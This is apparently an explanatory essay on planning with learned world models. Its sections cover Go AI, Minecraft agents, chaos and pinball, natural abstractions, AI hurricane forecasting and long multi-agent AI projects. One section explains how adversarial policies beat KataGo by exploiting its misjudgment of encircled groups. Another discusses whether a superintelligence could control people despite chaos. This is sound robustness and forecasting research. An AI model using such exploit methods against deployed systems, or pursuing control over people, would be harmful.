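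He and colleagues then let the search explore all actions equally, instead of favoring those that the prediction function recommended. To test the model alone, they also replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model. This search worked to some extent on the pole task but failed completely on the other two. When they restored the recommendations, planning did better than simply taking the recommended actions in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but the improvement was much smaller than with a perfect model. So besides saving time, the recommendations keep the search close to what the agent already does, where the model is more accurate, but this also makes it harder for the agent to discover a very different and better policy.

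### KataGo: exact rules, wrong judgments

A system can make this kind of mistake even when it has the exact rules. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, simulates moves exactly, like AlphaZero, instead of learning a model of the rules. It learns to evaluate who is winning in a given position and to suggest which moves to consider. It needs the evaluation because it can't search to the end of the game. MuZero learns both the evaluation and the model, so errors in either can lead to bad moves.

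In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo. Their attacker played only against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up which moves KataGo's network would suggest in any position. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Go players capture a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, the attacker first forms a small group and lets KataGo surround it. The attacker then surrounds the resulting ring of KataGo's stones. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

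The table shows how often the attack beat the strongest KataGo network of the time. A "visit" is one step of search, so with more visits KataGo searches longer before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Extra search helps because it sometimes finds the capture in time to prevent it. But the search still relies on the evaluation to score the positions where it stops, and on the move suggestions to choose which moves to examine. If both treat the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to examine the moves that would save it.

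The attacker loses even to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from its games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had used it for analysis, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. As with the poker programs, good results against ordinary opponents were a poor guide to how exploitable the program was.

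### Three attempts to fix it

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. By May 2023, the original attacker had stopped winning, even when KataGo used very little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different version of the same trick to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued this contest and tested two other defenses. One was to alternate between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other was to train a new Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighborhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that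 the rule might fail for larger groups. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

New attackers beat all three defenses, even when the defended program used 65,536 visits per move.

| Defense | Wins for a new attacker at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

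The failure of the vision transformer makes the developer's explanation unlikely. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect the training method. These programs learn by playing against themselves, so they may rarely meet an opponent that tries to capture a ring of stones.

Adding positions to the training made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research, reports that one new attacker beat the December 2023 network 65% of the time at 4,096 visits, but only 27% at 65,536. Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

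Each defense worked well against the attacks it had trained on. However, there are a huge number of possible rings, which differ in size, location and the stones inside them, and the programs didn't learn the general idea that a ring can be captured. A novice can learn this idea from a short explanation. Finding new attacks also took a lot of computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender.

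### Minecraft from recordings

Minecraft is much harder to model than Doom. Players explore a randomly generated landscape, gather materials and craft tools. Collecting a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and requires a series of tools that ends with an iron pickaxe.

An earlier agent, Dreamer 3, learned to do this by playing the game. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every copy trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, without human examples but with simplified controls for crafting. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained their next agent, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. Dreamer 4 could not try anything in the real game until the final test.

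Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the recorded video from the players' actions, then learned to imitate the players, and finally practiced inside its own model. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of 1,000 one-hour test games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent that only imitated the players, built on Google's Gemma 3 model, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Practice in the model helped most with the hardest items and made the agent faster.

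That is far from optimal, and Dreamer 4 didn't have to find its own subgoals, because Hafner and colleagues divided the job into tasks and gave the agent a fixed sequence to follow.

They also took precautions against the kind of failure seen in Doom. They trained the predictions on a random sample of the recordings, not just on clips in which players succeeded. A model trained only on successes would learn to predict that every attempt to mine iron produces iron. The agent started practice from situations in the recordings and was penalized for straying too far from how the human players behaved. To keep small errors from building up, they trained the model to continue from slightly corrupted frames.

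Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4's model by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier Minecraft model tested. In the earlier model, large structures appeared after the player had placed only a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play to predict what comes next, and items in the inventory sometimes change by themselves. These flaws could cause serious problems in a task that depends on keeping materials for many minutes.

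### Fewer, longer predictions

Even a fairly accurate model becomes unreliable when an agent applies it many times in a row, because each prediction starts from the previous one, including its errors. Suppose each step increases the existing error by 10% and adds one unit of new error. The total is about 6 units after five steps and 36 after sixteen. A second model that predicts all sixteen steps at once, with an error of 10 units, would be better for long plans but not for short ones.

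*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta and several universities, compared two models on recordings of robot arms. One predicted short steps, and the other predicted the result of a whole stretch of movement. Looking two seconds ahead took up to 16 predictions from the short-step model and one from the long-step model. The short-step model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the long-step model beyond about 1.5 seconds.

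Their planner uses both. It searches for a sequence of long movements that should end at the goal, takes the first predicted waypoint as a subgoal, and uses the short-step model to plan how to reach it. It then observes the result and plans again. Given a picture of the goal, a real robot arm using this planner moved a cup to the right place in 70% of trials and a box in 60%. Without waypoints, the same short-step model never succeeded at either task. Each step was chosen to bring the arm closer to the goal picture, but the arm first has to move away from its final position to pick up the object.

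Most of the remaining failures were near misses or errors in judging depth. The study suggests that the waypoints may leave out details needed for precise movements.

Adding waypoints can also make planning worse. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) added a similar long-step planner to a smaller model. Both studies used Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They took the goals from 25 to 75 steps later in recorded attempts.

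| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta study, without waypoints | 84% | 55% | 17% |
| Meta study, with waypoints | 89% | 78% | 61% |
| Smaller model, without waypoints | 94% | 53% | 18% |
| Smaller model, with waypoints | 89% | 39% | 15% |

The main problem in the smaller model was the search for waypoints, not the short-step planner. When Caselli and colleagues gave the planner real waypoints from the recordings, it succeeded 73% of the time at 50 steps.

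They compared the model's predictions for two kinds of two-stage plan. When the plan followed recorded movements that had actually reached the goal, the predicted endpoint had an error of 0.216. When the planner chose the movements, the error was 0.011, about twenty times smaller. But the first waypoint of these plans was a poor target for the robot, with an error of 0.347 compared with 0.081 for the recorded movements.

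When Caselli and colleagues restricted the search to movements similar to those in the training data, the success rate rose to 49% at 50 steps and 33% at 75. Also committing to a whole sequence of waypoints at the start raised the rate to 64% at 50 steps but lowered it to 22% at 75, because the planner could no longer correct a bad sequence. They tried many settings and chose the best for each distance, so these figures are probably somewhat too high.

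Other researchers have tried to keep the search within the range of the training data. *FF-JEPA* (2026) starts its search from actions typical of the recordings. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) restricts which subgoals the planner can consider, although its search is slower than acting without search. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (2026) trains a small network to propose the next subgoal, so the planner doesn't have to search many candidates each time.

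### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to collect new data. The agent acts in the real environment, records what happens, retrains its model and repeats the process. An agent that expects fireballs to disappear will soon be hit by one, and the retrained model will no longer reward that trick. Ha and Schmidhuber recommend this for tasks more complicated than theirs, where random play would never reach most of the world. Collecting real experience can be slow and expensive, however, and dangerous if a half-trained robot has to do it. KataGo's history also suggests that new data may correct only the particular mistakes that appear in it.

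Another approach is to penalize uncertainty by training several models on the same data and subtracting points from a plan when their predictions differ. In the earlier example, the planner chose between a familiar plan worth 105 points and ten unfamiliar ones worth 100 each. If it subtracts 20 points from its estimate for each unfamiliar plan, it makes the wrong choice 6% of the time instead of 97%. But if one unfamiliar plan were really worth 120, the penalty would make the planner rank the familiar plan above it about 69% of the time. The penalty also doesn't correct mistakes that all the models share. Ha and Schmidhuber note that uncertainty estimates help to some extent but don't fully solve the problem.

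The agent can also choose to look only a short way ahead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines a short rollout as a deliberately short simulation that starts from a situation the agent has visited. Errors then have less time to build up, and the agent is less likely to wander into situations the model has never seen. However, a five-step simulation can't show what happens at step 50, so the agent needs a learned evaluation, like Dreamer 4's, to estimate the value of the situation where the simulation stops. That evaluation can be as wrong as KataGo's was about rings. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues more generally that world models "do not eliminate planning risk; they relocate it".

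## Pinball and weather: when small details decide the outcome

KataGo's failure to recognize rings and the Doom agent's disappearing fireballs came from flaws in what the programs had learned, which better training might fix. But chaotic systems are hard to predict even for an agent that knows the rules perfectly, because tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially until they decide the outcome. An agent that needs to know the outcome can't rely on a summary, because any detail the summary drops may be the one that matters. Chaos is therefore the hardest test of the idea that abstraction can free an agent from the complexity of its environment.

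### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023) analyzes a simple pinball table in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Three disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, are near the top of the table, at least 5 cm apart. The player wants the ball to bounce between them for as long as possible.

Imagine two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles. If the radius is R, these angles differ by at least d/R, and the bounce doubles the difference. By the time the balls have traveled a distance L to the next disk, they are at least

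(2L/R) × d

apart. With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the gap grows at least fivefold with every bounce. The table shows what happens to two paths that start about one atom apart.

| Bounces | Distance between the paths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 12 | 2.4 cm |

After 12 bounces, one ball could hit the center of a disk while the other misses it. Better aim helps little. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter can predict its path for only three or four bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine bounces.

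Heninger assumes perfectly round disks, no friction, and two balls with exactly the same initial velocity. A real table is harder to predict. Placing the ball more precisely wouldn't get around the limit, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle a more definite position makes the velocity less definite. The limit of 12 bounces depends on the layout. If the disks were 2 cm apart, the same formula would guarantee only that the gap between the balls doubles with each bounce, and an atom-sized gap could take up to 28 bounces to reach 2.4 cm. The most important assumption for planning is that nobody touches the ball between bounces.

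An error can grow exponentially without becoming serious. If someone overestimates an investment by 1% and the investment doubles in value, the error doubles too but is still 1% of the total. In pinball, the error grows while the table stays the same size, so the error becomes larger relative to the table.

### A ceiling for any intelligence

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, draw a broader conclusion. They imagine a system with unlimited computing power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics. Even this system could not do much better than people at every task. Some tasks, like noughts and crosses, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. Others have a low ceiling because nobody can predict enough to do well. The argument for a low ceiling has four steps:

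1. To plan well, an agent has to predict the results of its actions.
2. In a chaotic system, uncertainty grows exponentially, and there is always some uncertainty at the start.
3. More precise measurements therefore extend the forecast only logarithmically.
4. Beyond some point, greater intelligence no longer improves the predictions, or the plans that depend on them.

Heninger and Johnson suggest that if chaos in the brain makes some human behavior unpredictable, even a superintelligence might find it hard to keep precise, long-term control over someone. They report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but it is unresolved whether this affects the behavior of the whole brain.

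They also accept that some things remain predictable in chaotic systems. Nobody can predict where a particular ball will be after 20 bounces, but it may be easy to predict how often balls stay between the disks that long. In more complicated systems, even such statistics can change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

### Playing around the chaos

Heninger's own article contains the most obvious reply. Professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. They score mostly in the parts of the table where they can predict the ball, and avoid the rest.

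Heninger thinks this supports the argument, because the professionals have to stay away from the chaos. Critics think it undermines the argument's first step, because the player wants points and can score many without predicting a bounce between the disks. In general, an agent has to predict the results of the actions it might reasonably choose. If one door leads to a chaotic maze and another leads straight to the highest possible reward, the agent can act optimally without knowing anything about the maze. The value equivalence principle similarly allows a model to be wrong about anything that doesn't affect the agent's choices.

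Another reply is that an agent doesn't need to predict as far ahead if it can keep correcting its errors. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce, using a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimeter. By the next bounce the error would be about half a millimeter, and the player could correct it before it grew further. The player could then guide the ball through a thousand bounces while looking only one bounce ahead. If the player corrected only every third bounce, the error would grow to about 1.25 cm before each correction. An agent can therefore make up for poor predictions by acting more often. People can keep a broom balanced on one hand this way, even though they can't predict which way it will lean in a minute.

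Chaos also makes small interventions powerful. If errors grow 125-fold over three bounces, so does the effect of a deliberate nudge. But the agent needs accurate measurements to choose the right nudge, and it loses control soon after it stops intervening. It also needs a way to intervene. A pinball player can't touch the ball between the disks, and nobody can steer a hurricane. People can still reduce the harm from a hurricane by evacuating a town or not building on the coast.

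Finally, a ceiling on some tasks is little evidence of a ceiling on others. Heninger and Johnson themselves write that there is undoubtedly "ample headroom" above humans on many tasks. Chaos would keep AI systems close to human level only if people had already found most of the world's predictable patterns, and the pinball calculation provides no evidence that they have.

Chaos can make it easier to get close to the best attainable result. Suppose a ball leaves the table on the left or the right equally often, and two agents each win a dollar when they guess the side correctly. The first can measure the ball's position to a thousandth of a millimeter, the second only to a millimeter. With five bounces to go, the first agent's error will grow to about 3 mm, so it will nearly always be right. The second will be right half the time and win about 50 cents less per game on average. With 20 bounces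 to go, both can only guess, so the second agent does as well as the first. Missing a detail adds to an agent's value loss only if a better-equipped agent could have used that detail.

### What survives in a box of gas

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that chaos is one of the main reasons good abstractions exist. A liter of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so a full description of their positions and velocities takes more than 10²³ numbers. Any uncertainty about the molecules' paths grows with each collision, so even very accurate measurements of individual molecules soon become useless for predicting where they will be.

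But the collisions don't amplify uncertainty about the total energy. In a sealed, insulated box, the energy, the volume and the number of particles stay the same. After a short time, these three numbers contain practically all the usable information about how the gas will behave, including its temperature and pressure. An agent that ignores everything else loses almost nothing, because chaos has made the other details useless.

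Heninger and Wentworth are answering different questions. Whether chaos makes abstraction easy or impossible depends on what the agent wants to know. In the idealized pinball game, the ball never slows down, so its starting speed is also its speed after 1,000 bounces, but nobody can predict its position by then. An agent whose reward depends on the speed needs only that one number to make perfect predictions, but no summary will help if the reward depends on the position.

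Wentworth's argument doesn't guarantee that the useful summary will be short. If predicting a system took nearly as many numbers as describing it in full, the abstraction would save almost nothing. Wentworth considers this an empirical question, and thinks the summary is usually small in practice.

### Would every mind use the same abstractions?

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis goes further, holding that the physical world can usually be summarized well, that the best summaries roughly match the concepts people use, and that many different kinds of minds would arrive at them. If so, researchers could expect to find familiar concepts inside an AI system, which would make the system easier to understand and to give the right goals.

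To make this precise, Wentworth defines a natural latent as a quantity that someone can work out from any one part of a system and that, once known, leaves each part with almost no further information about the others. The temperature of a gas in a box is an example. Two distant regions of the box are nearly independent once the temperature is known, and a thermometer in either region will show it. Agents with different models of the same data can translate a natural latent from one model to the other.

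Critics accept the mathematics but doubt that it covers most of the concepts that matter. Their main objections are:

- **The summary depends on the observer's goals.** A diver checking an air tank needs to know whether it contains traces of carbon monoxide. Energy, volume and particle number don't provide that information.
- **Physics leaves some choices open.** To calculate a gas's entropy, physicists divide its possible states into cells and count them. The result depends on the size of the cells, which the motion of the molecules doesn't determine.
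- **Gases are an unusually easy case.** The standard derivation assumes particles that barely interact, which is a poor description of liquids and solids.
- **Some small details last.** A mutation in a single gene can affect an animal's descendants for thousands of years, because cells copy it instead of letting noise erase it.
- **Similar AI systems may have learned from similar data.** Most evidence that networks develop the same features comes from models trained on human photographs. They might agree because people chose what to photograph.

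Wentworth grants that physical chaos alone can't account for every human concept. For example, it doesn't obviously explain whether a joke is funny. But Wentworth believes a more general version of the theory can account for them all. That version defines an abstraction as whatever information about a thing remains relevant far away from it.

The objection about goals seems right, but it doesn't refute the whole hypothesis. Once the diver has chosen a question, physics determines which measurements can answer it. Two very different minds that both wanted to predict the tank's pressure would probably need the same few numbers, but that is little reason to expect them to care about the same questions.

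### Weather in six-hour steps

Weather forecasting tests both sides of the argument because the atmosphere is chaotic and people care about specific outcomes, such as where a hurricane will hit. Conventional models calculate how air, heat and moisture move between the cells of a grid. Halving the width of the cells multiplies the computation by about eight, because it takes four times as many cells to cover the same area and twice as many time steps.

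Forecasters therefore used different models to predict a hurricane's path and the strength of its winds. Large air currents mostly determine the path, so global models with coarse grids predicted it best. Wind strength seemed to depend on small-scale processes near the center, which only detailed regional models could represent.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model that predicts both. Its input has 84 numbers, such as temperature and wind at various heights, for each of roughly a million points spaced about 28 km apart on a global grid. A neural network takes the two most recent states of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. It then uses its own prediction as input for the next step, and 60 steps make a 15-day forecast. Errors can build up over these steps, as they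 do in learned game models.

The network learned from about 20 terabytes of past atmospheric data and from records of nearly 5,000 storms. It doesn't solve the equations of physics. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center and a coauthor of the paper, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns in history without using physics.

Because nobody can predict a single outcome reliably, the model produces many possible ones. At each step, it makes small random changes to the network, so every run gives a different possible future. Training scores the runs as a group on how well they match the range of likely outcomes. A network trained only to minimize its average error would tend to average the possibilities. If a storm might go left or right, for example, that network might predict a weak storm in the middle.

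### The hurricane record

Alet and colleagues trained the model only on data from before 2023, then tested it on storms from 2023 and 2024. The table shows the average error in a storm's predicted position five days ahead.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 230 km |
| GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model | 335 km |
| ENS, the leading conventional global model | 370 km |

ENS was this accurate only up to about 3.75 days ahead, so the new model gave about 30 hours' more warning. The new model's average error in predicting wind speed three days ahead was also about 7 km/h smaller than that of the main US regional model. Alet and colleagues compare each of these gains to a decade of progress with conventional models.

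The wind speed result is the more surprising, because the model has no direct information about anything much smaller than 28 km. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the model's input is 100 times coarser than traditional models' input. A smaller version with points 111 km apart also does well, and researchers don't yet fully understand why. Large-scale data apparently contain more information about a storm's strength than meteorologists had thought.

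But a coarse grid can also cause leaks. Averaging over a wide area hides a storm's strongest winds, so earlier AI models consistently underestimated them. In 2025, the European weather center's AI model predicted storm strength worse than a simple historical average would have, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). Correcting the model's output cut this error to about a third of its original size in tests on the same season. DeepMind's model avoids most of the problem because it was trained directly on records of storm winds.

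Conventional models are still useful. Forecasters often average the predictions of several models into a consensus forecast. When Alet and colleagues used a weighted combination of their model and this consensus, the error in the predicted path was on average 28% lower than with the consensus alone. The error in wind speed was only 6% lower, and at longer ranges the consensus alone predicted wind speed better than DeepMind's model did.

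The model has also done well in real time. Lowry reports that through September 6, 2026, its five-day predictions of storm paths in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were up to 30% more accurate than the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Its wind speed predictions were about as accurate as the official ones. None of these storms was an Atlantic hurricane, because the season's only one, Isaias, came in October (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026). Conventional models at first predicted that Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026).

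The official forecasts are a strong baseline. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*, found that the center's Atlantic path forecasts set accuracy records at every range in 2024, the year before it began using DeepMind's model. The center also gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors, but its early predictions shifted much more between updates than the center's did. Officials who have to order an evacuation may prefer a slightly less accurate forecast that doesn't reverse every six hours.

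### How far ahead?

Heninger and Johnson write that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when they predict worse than historical averages for the same place. They note that forecasts have improved at a steady rate, and guess that this took exponentially more computing power because the problem gets exponentially harder. If so, weather forecasting would fit Simon's argument well. Suppose forecast errors double every two days. Halving the initial error then extends a forecast by two days, and extending it by ten days requires measurements 32 times as accurate.

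DeepMind's model starts from the European weather center's estimate of the current atmosphere, so better measurements can't explain its 30-hour advantage over that center's own ENS. Some of ENS's error must have come from the conventional model rather than from chaos. DeepMind's model also needs far less computing power, producing a forecast in less than a minute on one specialized chip. A better abstraction therefore greatly improved forecasts of a chaotic system while using less computation, though such gains must stop once chaos is the only remaining source of error.

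It is unclear how close forecasters are to that limit. Alet and colleagues report that their model beat ENS on 99.2% of the combinations of weather variable, height and forecast length they tested, up to 15 days ahead. But one model can beat another at 15 days even if neither is much better than a historical average.

Some large-scale patterns can be predicted much further ahead. NOAA predicted the very strong El Niño of 2026, a warming of the tropical Pacific, months in advance. El Niño tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes and encourage Pacific ones, and it did so that year. Nobody could have predicted in the spring that Isaias would hit Florida in October, but an insurer that needed only a rough idea of the season could have planned for the season as a whole.

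### Rare and unprecedented storms

A model that learns from the past might fail on rare events, and the most dangerous storms are rare. Rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots (56 km/h) within a day, is especially hard to predict. Researchers score these forecasts by dividing the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events. DeepMind's model raised the best score from just under 0.3 to 0.5. A score of 0.3 means about 23 false alarms and missed events for every ten correct warnings, while a score of 0.5 means ten.

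Running more forecasts helps catch unlikely outcomes. If a disaster has a 1-in-200 chance, 50 forecasts will all miss it 78% of the time, while 1,000 will all miss it less than 1% of the time. This matters when a precaution is very cheap compared with the damage it prevents. Alet and colleagues found that 1,000 forecasts made seven days ahead were more useful than 50 made five days ahead for precautions that cost a thousandth of the potential loss.

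They argue that these results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extreme events. That is fair for rare events that have happened before. The 2025 Atlantic season had three hurricanes in Category 5, the highest, but 2005 had even more, according to Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*. The training records therefore included such storms. The equations in a conventional model would still apply to a storm stronger than any on record, but a learned model would have to extrapolate beyond its training data. We can't judge from good results on past seasons how well it would do that.

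### Systems without a shortcut

Chaos limits prediction because nobody can measure the starting state perfectly. Wolfram describes a limit that would remain even with perfect measurements. A system is computationally irreducible if the only general way to predict it is to follow its rules step by step. Finding its state after a billion steps then takes about a billion steps of work, even on a fast computer.

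Wolfram thinks the world is full of such systems, but he also thinks each must contain infinitely many pockets of reducibility, where a shortcut does exist. For example, a complicated rule might turn over exactly two of a million coins at each step. There may be no shortcut for predicting which coins will show heads after a billion steps. But each step changes the number of heads by two or leaves it the same, so if that number starts even, it stays even.

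This concession helps an agent only if a pocket contains something it cares about. Knowing that the number of heads is even doesn't help someone who has bet on the first coin. Wolfram suggests that brains manage by exploiting the pockets that matter for their purposes, that science gradually finds more of them, and that bigger brains might use more at once. The hurricane model fits this description, since it extracted information about a storm's winds from data that meteorologists had considered too coarse to contain it.

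## AI agents on long projects: mathematics, software and freelance work

DeepMind's hurricane model makes a 15-day forecast by repeating the same kind of step 60 times. Writing a large program or proving a theorem takes thousands of different steps, and nobody can list them in advance because each result affects what to do next. AI agents have begun to finish such projects. These agents are language models that run in a loop, where they take an action, such as running code, read the result and choose the next action.

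### How agents divide a job

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple team of nine agents. One, the project manager, reads the assignment, looks through the existing files, splits the work into eight parts and gives each part to a separate coding agent. All nine run on the same model, but each has its own conversation and can't see the others' reasoning. They communicate only through instructions, shared files and, in some versions, messages.

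An agent working alone can divide a job in a similar way. It writes a plan to a file so that it can return to it after hundreds of actions, and it tests each part before starting the next. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent also periodically replaces its older history with a short summary.

The plan is a list of subgoals. A delegated subtask works much like an option that ends when the tests pass. The summary is a state abstraction, because the agent behaves the same way after any two histories with the same summary.

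All of these can lose important details. Suppose a client mentions at the start that the program must work without an internet connection. If the summary omits this, the agent may build a good program that the client can't use. Delegation can also produce parts that don't match. If one agent's code writes the day before the month and another's reads the month first, each part works alone, but the finished program reads March 4 as April 3.

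Tests prevent many errors from spreading. If a program has 50 parts and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. If a test catches 95% of faulty parts and the agent redoes any part that fails, that chance rises to about 95%. But the mismatched dates would pass every test of a single part, so somebody also has to test the assembled program.

### Ten thousand agents on one theorem

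The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000.

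OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The official problem has four versions. Two ask for a proof that the flow stays smooth, and two ask for a proof that it can break down. OpenAI gave the opposing versions to separate groups.

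The agents also worked on easier problems. One was whether a fluid with no viscosity and no outside force can break down, and nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution as a starting point. After the groups had tried different approaches for a while, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

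People therefore made some of the most important decisions about how to divide the work. They chose the easier problem that turned out to be a stepping stone, and decided when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes and when to pool ideas. The agents also relied heavily on an unusual strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Quanta Magazine. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about his progress with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and then adopted the method they were using, which OpenAI denies.

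OpenAI has documented how it divided the problem among groups, but not how the agents in the successful group shared the work or how many of them contributed to the final proof. While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens for every message sent. Unless the messages were very long, most of what they wrote never reached other agents.

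OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model. At that price, the Navier–Stokes part would cost $6.5 million. Nobody knows how much of this work was necessary, so the result is not evidence that the agents searched efficiently.

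### Why a checked lemma doesn't pass on errors

Once the agents had a proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument.

Long proofs consist of lemmas, which are smaller results that the main argument uses. If one agent proves a lemma and another uses it to prove the theorem, the second agent needs to know only what the lemma states. If Lean accepts both the lemma's proof and the argument that the theorem follows from the lemma, the theorem is true. A summary of a half-finished program doesn't provide this kind of guarantee, because details it leaves out can cause trouble later.

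An exact checker helps more as proofs get longer. If a proof has 200 lemmas and agents get each one right with probability 0.99, the whole proof is right only 13% of the time. With the checker, agents can retry each lemma whose proof fails, which adds only about 1% to the number of attempts. Voting, as in MAKER, can let through a mistake that the model makes repeatedly, but Lean will reject it every time. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* points out that the people who use the result also don't have to trust whoever produced it.

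However, Lean doesn't check whether a lemma is useful, so a team could prove a thousand lemmas that together don't prove the theorem. It also doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one people wanted. OpenAI's proof is about a fluid with an outside force, and checking it wouldn't settle what happens without one.

The Lean check shows that the proof is correct. In OpenAI's timeline, the Lean work came after the search, so it isn't evidence that checked lemmas helped the agents find the proof.

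### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it would be expected to complete half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it would succeed four times out of five. To find them, METR runs each model on more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve of roughly this form:

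P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. A model can therefore have a long 50% horizon and still be unreliable on much shorter tasks.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them faster. A model succeeds about half the time on tasks at its horizon, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

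METR doesn't count a task as long if someone can easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour math problems still count as one-hour tasks. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. Because the measure leaves out the work that is easiest to divide, growth in the horizon is stronger evidence than a large number of finished subtasks would be.

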